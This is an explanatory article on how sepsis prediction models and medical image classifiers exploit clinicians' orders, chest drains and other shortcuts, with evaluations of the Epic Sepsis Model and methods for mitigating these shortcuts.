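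Developers need to test orders entered on time separately from late entries. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models for critically ill children, recommends strict timestamps and, where labels depend on local habits such as ordering blood cultures, further analyses to show that those habits don't account for the performance. This matters most for sepsis, where the first orders often come before the diagnosis. The time of an order doesn't show why it was placed. A white blood cell count at 4 am may mean that a doctor is worried or that the ward draws blood from everyone at that hour, so a developer has to ask the ward.

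## Sepsis models scored before and after clinicians act

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors can struggle to tell who needs intensive care and who can go home with a prescription. A sepsis model is therefore most useful if it gives warning before anyone suspects the condition.

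Much of the evidence on whether such models do so concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover 54% of American patients according to its chief executive, released the model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a risk. Epic built it on data from three health care organisations. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, which are a process feature.

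In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, then used by hundreds of hospitals, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the performance Epic had reported. The disagreement was partly over labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

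At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of six, the model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 did not, and an alert might have helped them most.

### One set of scores and three cut-offs

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the same model performed before clinicians began to act. The study used scores the model had produced during routine care at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, covering 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis.

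Records don't show when a doctor first suspected sepsis, so the researchers used whichever of four orders came first as a recognition proxy, a sign that clinicians already suspected it. The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a measurement of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that includes all predictions up to the time the patient meets the criteria therefore counts some made after clinicians had acted.

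For each stay, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before a cut-off and compared the stays with and without sepsis. They then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

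Sensitivity and predictive value are for the hospital's threshold of six. The top row includes scores from days when the patient already had sepsis, so it can't measure early warning. In the bottom row, the predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so before clinicians acted, a patient with an alert was about as likely to develop sepsis as a patient picked at random.

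In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally", clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

The AUROC also varied by type of order. It was 0.53 for predictions made before the first blood culture and 0.61 for those made before fluids. It was 0.49 with the two diagnostic orders (cultures and lactate) as the cut-off, and 0.55 with the two treatment orders (antibiotics and fluids). Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a model scored only on predictions made before the culture would lose an especially informative signal.

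Timing explains some of this variation. Doctors ordered fluids for only 29% of septic patients, typically a few minutes after the patient met the criteria, so the fluids cut-off removed few predictions. Diagnostic orders tended to come earlier than treatment orders, so using them as the cut-off left the model less time and less information.

### Early predictions also have less data

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 could mean that the model depends on clinicians' orders. It could also mean that predicting early is harder for any model, because less is known about the patient. When the first of the four orders came, septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria.

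Kamran and colleagues checked in two ways whether a shortage of data explained the fall in performance. They first divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders were on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before the first sign of treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The gap was smaller in the groups with more data, so a shortage of data probably explains some but not all of it.

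They also built a comparison model without orders, another logistic regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria and 0.51 before the first sign of treatment.

This model did not use orders as inputs, but its AUROC still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's. On this comparison, more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC would have occurred without orders as inputs. The remaining 0.06 is only a rough estimate of the effect of orders, because the two models differ in other ways and a nursing score may itself reflect a nurse's worry. Kamran and colleagues conclude that Epic's model was more sensitive to the timing of treatment, potentially because of inputs that incorporate clinicians' intuition. The data support that conclusion, but they don't support attributing the whole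 fall to those inputs.

### How an informative score can fall below chance

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and its confidence interval, 0.46 to 0.48, excludes 0.5. Patients who never developed sepsis therefore tended to have higher scores than those who did. This is more likely to result from using each patient's highest score than from the model ranking risk backwards, because patients who are scored more often have more chances to get a high score.

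Suppose a model scores a patient without sepsis 100 times, with a 1% chance of an alert each time. The chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the model scores a patient who is about to develop sepsis 10 times before a doctor acts, with a 2% chance of an alert each time, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The patient without sepsis is more than three times as likely to trigger at least one alert, even though each score is half as likely to trigger one.

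If all that counts is whether a patient ever had an alert, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two chances. Here that is 0.5 + (0.18 − 0.63)/2 = 0.27. Changing only the number of scores gives very different results for the same model:

| Scores per septic patient | Scores per other patient | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.89 |

The example treats each score as an independent draw. A real patient's successive scores are correlated, so the effect in a hospital would be smaller.

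At Michigan, septic patients met the sepsis criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. At one score every 20 minutes, that allows about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, enough for about 258 scores. The main text doesn't specify when scoring ended for patients without sepsis, some of whom would also have had cultures or antibiotics ordered. If the analysis kept all scores up to discharge for most patients without sepsis, the imbalance in the number of scores lowered both the 0.62 and the 0.47.

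The AUROC of 0.87, by contrast, may be too high. It was calculated from every patient's scores until discharge, and septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours, three times as long as the others. Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 may therefore come from differences in how many scores each patient had.

The study's checks only partly address this. The analysis by amount of data split the septic patients into groups but compared each group with all the patients without sepsis, so it did not equalise observation time. The order-free model is a better check because the researchers applied the same cut-offs to it and Epic's model still fell further. But unequal observation could affect the two models differently if one model's scores are more erratic.

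Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured this bias in a different model. They trained a neural network on intensive care records from Boston and tested it on 40,132 stays in Berlin. To equalise observation time, they paired each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen patient who had developed sepsis within the first patient's length of stay. They then ignored the non-septic patient's scores after that point in the stay. When they used each patient's highest score, this matching raised the AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin and by 0.04 on the American test data.

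A correction of that size would raise Michigan's 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55, which is above chance but still of little use. This estimate is speculative because the model and the patients were different. The sensitivity of 20% is a firmer result. It means that four out of five septic patients had no alert before the first order, and it doesn't depend on how long the hospital observed patients without sepsis.

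Using each patient's highest score can also make a model look too good. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model in two ways on the same 31,951 Boston-area hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The patient-level evaluation used one score per hospitalization. The prediction-level evaluation used the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

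| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

In these hospitals, the median stay was 6.8 days for patients with sepsis but 4.7 hours for those without it, who therefore had few chances to trigger a false alarm. The patient-level method also used septic patients' highest score from the eight hours before onset and discarded any earlier false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this method systematically inflates performance.

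Bias accounts for only part of the difference between 0.86 and 0.62, however, because the two figures measure different things. The lower one is an average of separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so it does not reflect any accuracy gained by assigning higher risks in the first hours of a stay, when most of the sepsis occurred.

The researchers also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one goes off, a common hospital practice. This reduced the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, and that muting then hides the alerts closer to onset.

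### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records, which they could not do with the first version. The training label also changed to a clinical definition called Sepsis-3.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that one likely reason for the first version's poor results was that it used antibiotics as an input, and that the new version addressed such concerns. But the new version still uses process features. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list diagnoses, drugs given and procedures among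 its inputs, alongside vital signs and laboratory values.

The validation by Wong, Currey and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, 3.3% of them with sepsis. As a recognition proxy, the researchers used the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture of blood or another body fluid. The predictive values below are for thresholds chosen at each site to catch 60% of septic patients:

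| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Excluding predictions made after clinicians recognized sepsis lowered the new version's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, whereas the first version's had fallen by 0.15 in the earlier Michigan study. The researchers also ran the first version silently on the same patients. Its AUROC for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. The new version did better at every site, whether predictions were cut off when patients met the criteria or when clinicians recognized sepsis.

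The old model's scores vary so much between studies that these figures should not be compared directly with earlier ones. The model scored 0.62 among Michigan's inpatients and, unchanged, 0.84 at one of the four systems. One reason may be that the new study included everyone who came to an emergency department, many of whom went home within hours and were never likely to have sepsis. The choice of patients made a large difference in Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, where version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

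How long patients were observed may also have contributed to the differences between sites. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, patients without sepsis had a median stay of about 5 hours, close to the time that septic patients took to meet the criteria. Patients without sepsis stayed about twice that time at Michigan and three times at Oregon, so they had more chances to reach a high score. The researchers give other explanations, including more complex patients and more sepsis that began in the hospital, which is harder to predict. The published figures don't separate these causes.

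The AUROCs also exclude some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. The researchers therefore excluded septic patients who met the criteria in that hour without such a result, from 9.8% of septic patients at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

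Even with the better model, most alerts are false. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

### Alerts that may prompt the orders

During the four-system validation, version 2 was already sending alerts to staff. Suppose the model's score crosses the threshold at 2 pm, a doctor sees the alert and orders a lactate test and a blood culture at 2.10, and antibiotics follow at 3. The evaluation would count 2.10 as the time of clinician recognition and give the model a ten-minute lead, even though the alert caused the order. If the patient also has organ dysfunction, the culture and antibiotics help meet the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert also helps produce the positive label used to score the model.

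Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The incidence of sepsis did not differ significantly from past rates at the four systems, and all four had already been using alerts from the model's first version, with the same procedures for responding.

Neither reason is conclusive. The past rates came from a period when the old alerts could also have prompted orders. Alerts can also change which patients get a culture without changing the total number of cases. The problem is worse for the comparison between versions, because only the new version's alerts reached staff during the study. Any orders those alerts prompted would agree more with the new version's scores than with the old version's.

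Studies in which nobody saw the scores are better evidence. Dutta and colleagues evaluated silent version 2 scores from 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and found an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. Tuttle and colleagues' patient-level figure of 0.86 also came from silent scores. Both are within the range of the four-system study, so live alerts are unlikely to explain most of version 2's performance at the patient level.

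It is also unclear how strongly the alerts affect doctors. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which the first version did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and others, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study identified sepsis by billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases.

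### Labels made from cultures and antibiotics

Sepsis-3 requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least two points on a standard score based on measurements of several organs. Researchers infer suspicion from what doctors did, because a computer can't read it from a chart. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first within a set time of the culture.

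The label therefore depends on some of the same actions that the evaluation treats as signs that clinicians have recognized sepsis. Like an untreated collapsed lung in the earlier example, an infection that doctors overlook counts as a negative. If doctors missed 10 of a ward's 100 septic patients, a model that flagged only those 10 would be doing what hospitals most want, but the evaluation would record 10 false alarms and no correct alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that their study could not include untreated sepsis.

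The dependence can be even stronger. The Berlin data used by Do and colleagues contained no culture results, so the researchers inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Only the 5,351 patients who had antibiotics for that long could count as septic, and 4,134 (77%) of them did. A model that predicted only which patients would receive long courses of antibiotics would have done very well on this label.

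Studies that cite the same definition also apply it differently. The four-system study accepted antibiotics from 72 hours before the culture to 24 hours after it. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* describes a rule that allows antibiotics up to 72 hours after the culture. A patient who starts antibiotics two days after a culture could have sepsis under the second rule but not the first. Tuttle and colleagues used a simplified score for organ dysfunction.

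Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on the same patients and the same scores. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, on which American hospitals report the quality of their care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance:

| Definition | What sets the onset time | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
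| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

They then repeated the test using only predictions made before certain orders. Stopping at orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. For Sepsis-3, this result is almost guaranteed. If the onset time is the time of a culture or antibiotics, the original evaluation already stopped at about that point, so a second cut-off there removes almost no predictions.

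SEP-1 gives a more informative test because its onset time comes from the patient's measurements. Under SEP-1, the AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before cultures and antibiotics. This is some of the best evidence that version 2 depends less on clinicians' actions than version 1 did.

Lactate matters because it isn't part of the Sepsis-3 rule for suspected infection, but the results for it are harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions from before the first lactate order. In the four-system study, the same kind of cut-off lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

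A change in the mix of patients could explain the larger fall. As the AUROC fell, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That area summarizes positive predictive value across thresholds and, like predictive value, is larger when the condition is more common. If the filter mostly kept patients who eventually had a lactate test, it would have left a sicker group, in which septic patients are harder to tell from the rest. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinician recognition did not degrade significantly under any definition, which seems hard to reconcile with their lactate result.

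The label's onset time may also come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

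A model can therefore predict Sepsis-3 a few hours ahead and still warn later than a doctor would want. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the median warning from version 2 at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before onset. In the four-system study, the median was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 at MetroHealth, but 7.3 at Michigan and 10.3 in Oregon. The comparison with clinicians is loose because it relies on only eight written cases, and clinicians asked to study a case may notice more than they would on a busy ward. Weissman and colleagues recommend training models to predict outcomes that match the decisions clinicians make at the bedside.

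## Traces of treatment and equipment in medical images

Sepsis models can pick up clinicians' suspicion from orders and drug lists. Medical images carry similar information because they show what staff have already done to the patient. A chest X-ray may show a drain or the cables of a heart monitor. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with ink before they photograph it. Radiographers usually X-ray patients standing up but take a portable machine to the bedside of those too ill to stand, so the patient's position and the type of machine both reflect how ill staff judged the patient to be. Many X-rays also have a tag in one corner that gives the side of the body or identifies the hospital.

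The simplest evidence that a network can respond to such traces comes from ink markings on skin. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Winkler and others, who added these markings to close-up photographs of skin lesions and found that this could reverse a network's output. The lesion stays the same, so only the ink can explain the change. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) mention bandages as another shortcut in diagnosing skin cancer.

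### Hospitals, scanners and schedules

Ghitu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and others as an early report of models that used hospital tags to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. A tag shows nothing about a patient's lungs, but it can help a model predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have it.

A tag that shows where an X-ray was taken can raise a program's AUROC on images pooled from several sites. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from a hospital with many severely ill patients, 300 of whom have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a clinic where only 20 do. The hospital supplies 94% of the images with pneumonia (300 of 320) and 42% of those without it (700 of 1,680). A program that uses the tag only to tell the two sites apart therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.94 − 0.42)/2 = 0.76 on the pooled images. At either site alone, it gives every patient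 the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The early COVID-19 datasets were a more extreme case. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), DeGrave and others found in 2021 that almost all the positive X-rays in one widely used dataset came from a single source, while the negatives came from other hospitals and other periods. Models trained on it used markers, written annotations and the pattern of the image borders. DeGrave and others also found that networks used how patients were positioned for their X-rays.

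Covering the tags would not have solved the problem. Müller and Berens note that a model may have several redundant shortcuts and can switch to another when developers remove one. DeGrave and others also concluded that testing on data from elsewhere is not enough to show that a model is reliable. One reason may be that hospitals have similar practices. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients lying down, a model that relies on the patient's position will do well at a new hospital too.

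Badgeley and others reported in 2019 that data about scanners and scheduling explained much of a model's performance in predicting hip fractures. Someone who has just fallen typically has an X-ray in an emergency department at short notice, while someone with years of hip pain has an appointment. The scanner used and the time of the X-ray can therefore help to predict a fracture, much as the time of a blood test helps to predict death.

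### What networks learn from chest drains

Researchers have studied chest drains more closely than any other trace. The original finding came from a 2020 paper by Oakden-Rayner and others, who used NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They called the problem hidden stratification, meaning that a good average hides poor results in an important subgroup. According to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

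Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues set out to check this with different training data. They trained networks on CheXpert, another large public collection, which had no labels for drains. Two data science students taught themselves to recognise drains and labelled images until they had 300 collapsed lungs with one. The researchers then compared either these 300 or 300 collapsed lungs without drains with the same 300 images that showed neither a collapse nor a drain:

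| Test images | Training images | AUROC, all collapsed lungs drained | AUROC, none drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CheXpert | 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH-CXR14 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| NIH-CXR14 | 24,000 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Training on six times as much data improved every figure but left most of the gap between drained and undrained lungs. When the larger model was tested on the other collection, its AUROC fell by 0.04 for lungs with drains and by 0.11 for those without. This may be because a drain looks much the same everywhere, while the faint edge of a collapsed lung is harder to recognise in images from unfamiliar equipment.

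These comparisons have a weakness. If doctors mostly drain large collapses, and these are easier to see, even a network that ignored drains would do better on the drained cases. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, recorded the size of each collapse in 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Among patients with one collapsed lung, 40% of those with a drain and 41% of those without had a gap of less than 1 cm between lung and chest wall, while 28% and 32%, respectively, had a gap of more than 2 cm. Size therefore cannot explain why an intermediate version of the researchers' own software had an AUROC of 0.77 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.60 for those without.

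In the Munich data, 75% of the patients with one collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 13% of the patients without a collapsed lung. A program that responded only to drains would have an AUROC of 0.81. The established networks in the study, trained on public X-rays without markings of the diseased area, reached at most 0.778. When Rueckel and colleagues compared patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who had a drain but no visible collapse, the intermediate software could no longer tell the two groups apart.

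The strongest result against the worry that models detect chest drains rather than collapsed lungs comes from a commercial product, Annalise CXR. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 2,557 chest examinations from Australia and the United States. For simple pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that does not push the heart and other central structures aside, the AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains. For tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous type that does displace them, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 among patients without drains.

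The test could have revealed dependence on drains. The counts in the paper imply that 61% of patients with a simple collapse had a drain, compared with about 7% of the rest. A program that detected only drains would have scored 0.77 overall and 0.5 in the subgroup without drains.

Seah and colleagues suggest that the product did well because its developers trained it to report 124 separate findings, including drains. Learning to identify drains separately would make a network less likely to mistake one for a collapsed lung. As circumstantial evidence, they point out that AUROC fell most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels did not cover. They add that a collapse is also harder to see in someone lying down, which would explain the fall just as well.

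Most of the paper's authors worked for the product's maker, although Oakden-Rayner, who led the 2020 study, was also an author and declared no interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 simple collapses had no drain. The result therefore shows that a model can avoid depending on drains, at least on data like its training data, but not that labelling drains will always prevent the problem. Seah and colleagues suspect that a model may rely more on associated features when the disease is harder to see.

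### A gap between men and women

Shortcuts can also make a model work better for one group of patients than another when staff treat the groups differently. Earlier studies found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap in detecting collapsed lungs to chest drains.

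In CheXpert, about half of both the men and the women with a collapsed lung had a drain. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A model that responds to drains therefore raises more false alarms in men. Based on these figures, a model that used only the presence of a drain would have an AUROC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

Olesen and colleagues trained networks to detect collapsed lungs, using data with equal numbers of men and women. The networks predicted a collapse with higher confidence when a chest drain was visible, regardless of the patient's sex and whether the lung had actually collapsed. On test images with the natural distribution of drains, the AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When the researchers made drains equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

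A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real, and the patients also differed in their other diseases, which Olesen and colleagues mention as another possible explanation. Some of the drain labels came from people without medical training. Still, the networks were more confident for patients with drains in both sexes, which fits the drain explanation well. That explanation may also explain why training on equal numbers of men and women had not removed the gap, since doing so does not change the difference in drains.

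The same study found a new candidate shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. A method for finding groups of images on which a model fails led the researchers to heart-monitor cables. They checked 100 images from each of the groups on which the model did best and worst:

| | Cables visible, best group | Cables visible, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
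| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The model did well when cables appeared with atelectasis and badly when they appeared without it. This is consistent with the model treating the cables as a sign of the disease, but the researchers did not test this by varying the cables while keeping the rest of the image fixed.

### Drains and newer image models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on many images. They keep this network frozen and train only a small classifier on the features it produces. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested whether the drain shortcut still occurs with this approach. They used two medical foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, and a DenseNet, a conventional network that they trained in full.

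In one study's training images, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, as did 25% of the other patients. The study then made an easy and a hard comparison. In the easy one, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. In the hard one, every patient had a drain except those with a collapsed lung. A program that only detected drains would have an AUROC of 1 in the easy comparison and 0 in the hard one.

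The conventional network came close to that, with 0.995 and 0.23. MedSigLIP scored 0.89 and 0.57, and MedImageInsight 0.90 and 0.64. The foundation models did much better in the hard comparison, but the gap between their two scores was still large. Freezing a network doesn't remove information about drains from its features, and training rewards a small classifier for using that information just as it does a large one.

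These results are for specialised medical models with a trained classifier on top. They don't show how a general chat assistant would answer a question about an X-ray, since nobody has trained it on a set of images in which drains and collapsed lungs appear together in this way.

Chest tubes also still seem to cause problems in practice. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites earlier studies that list chest tubes, skin folds and rib edges among the common causes of false alarms.

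### Marking the diseased region

One remedy is to train the network on where the disease is. Rueckel and colleagues had annotators trace the edge of the collapsed lung on the training images. The first part of their software learns to draw this edge on a new image, and the second estimates the probability of a collapse. A drain may help with the estimate, but it does not show where the edge runs.

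The researchers compared the intermediate version, for which about half of the collapsed lungs in training had a traced edge, with a final version for which all of them did:

| AUROC for one collapsed lung | Intermediate version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Collapsed lungs with a drain | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Collapsed lungs without a drain | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The gap between drained and undrained lungs shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. Accuracy rose even though the final version was trained on a third fewer images. The remaining bias was clearest for collapses of less than 1 cm, perhaps because annotators could outline only larger ones, which left few small collapses in the training set.

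Tracing may not account for all of the improvement. The intermediate version already had 2,349 traced images and still depended heavily on drains. The final version was also trained on new images from several clinics. Some came from the Munich hospital and included patients with and without drains in both the collapsed and the healthy groups, which would weaken the shortcut even without tracing. The researchers had also dropped the collapsed-lung labels that software had extracted from written reports.

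The main advantage of this method is that developers don't have to know what the shortcut is. A network that has to find the edge of the lung has less need to rely on a drain, a cable or anything else that nobody thought to check. The method takes more labour but does not reduce accuracy. Annotators traced nearly 4,000 collapsed lungs, and radiologists verified the results. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, describe a later system whose training also included annotated X-rays of patients lying down. They say this helped to reduce false alarms from drains, but they did not test that claim separately. Both studies had authors from Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment.

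Ghitu and colleagues work from the other direction and mark what is irrelevant. Their starting point is an older method that adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the marked pixels)²

Sensitivity here means how quickly the output changes as the marked pixels change, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty can fail because a network can be insensitive to the marked pixels in one image and very sensitive to them in an almost identical one. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the greatest sensitivity they can find when they make small changes to the marked area. They report 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and say that marking a fifth of the training images is enough.

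This version requires someone to know where the shortcut is, or to know where the disease is and mark everything else. A tag in the corner of an X-ray is easy to mask, but a chest drain is harder because it can cross the part of the chest where the network has to detect the collapsed lung.

### Balancing the training data

If developers know which images contain the shortcut, they can change how often each combination of shortcut and diagnosis appears in training. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, they could show the network each of the 20 undrained collapsed lungs four times and each of the 45 drained patients without a collapse nineteen times. Drains would then be equally common in patients with and without a collapse, so a drain by itself would not help the network predict one.

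Repeating the rare images means that the network trains on the same 45 images nineteen times each, and it may memorise them instead of learning anything general. The alternative is to discard images until the groups match, but this leaves only 130 of the 1,000. Giving the rare images more weight in the loss has much the same effect as repeating them.

Two other methods need fewer images labelled for the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the usual way and then retrains only its last layer on a small balanced set. Just Train Twice needs no shortcut labels in training. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. In the drain example, those would tend to be collapsed lungs without a drain, but they would also include images with wrong labels.

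In Kina and Petersen's experiments, retraining the last layer raised the conventional network's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.45 in the hard comparison, where drains were misleading, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.81 in the easy one. Retraining therefore reduced the network's reliance on drains but left it slightly worse than chance in the hard comparison.

### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Other methods aim to control what the network represents internally. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that learns to detect the shortcut from the network's features, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. Another approach splits the features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them.

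Müller and Berens compared these methods with balancing in a benchmark published in February 2026. They used three tasks, each with one known shortcut:

- on handwritten digits, telling 0–4 from 5–9, with the thickness of the stroke as the shortcut;
- on CheXpert X-rays, detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, with the patient's sex as the shortcut;
- on scans of the retina, detecting drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

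They selected training images so that the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. They then tested each model on the dataset's original test images, on a balanced set in which the shortcut was uninformative, and on a reversed set in which it pointed the wrong way 95% of the time. The AUROCs for the two medical tasks were:

| Method | Effusion, original | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, original | Drusen, reversed |
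|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Split, distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Split, distance correlation, with balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Split, mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Split, maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

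The methods in the last four rows differ in how they measure dependence between the two parts. Plain balancing did about as well as any of the more elaborate methods on the X-rays, but the best split methods clearly outperformed it on the retinal scans.

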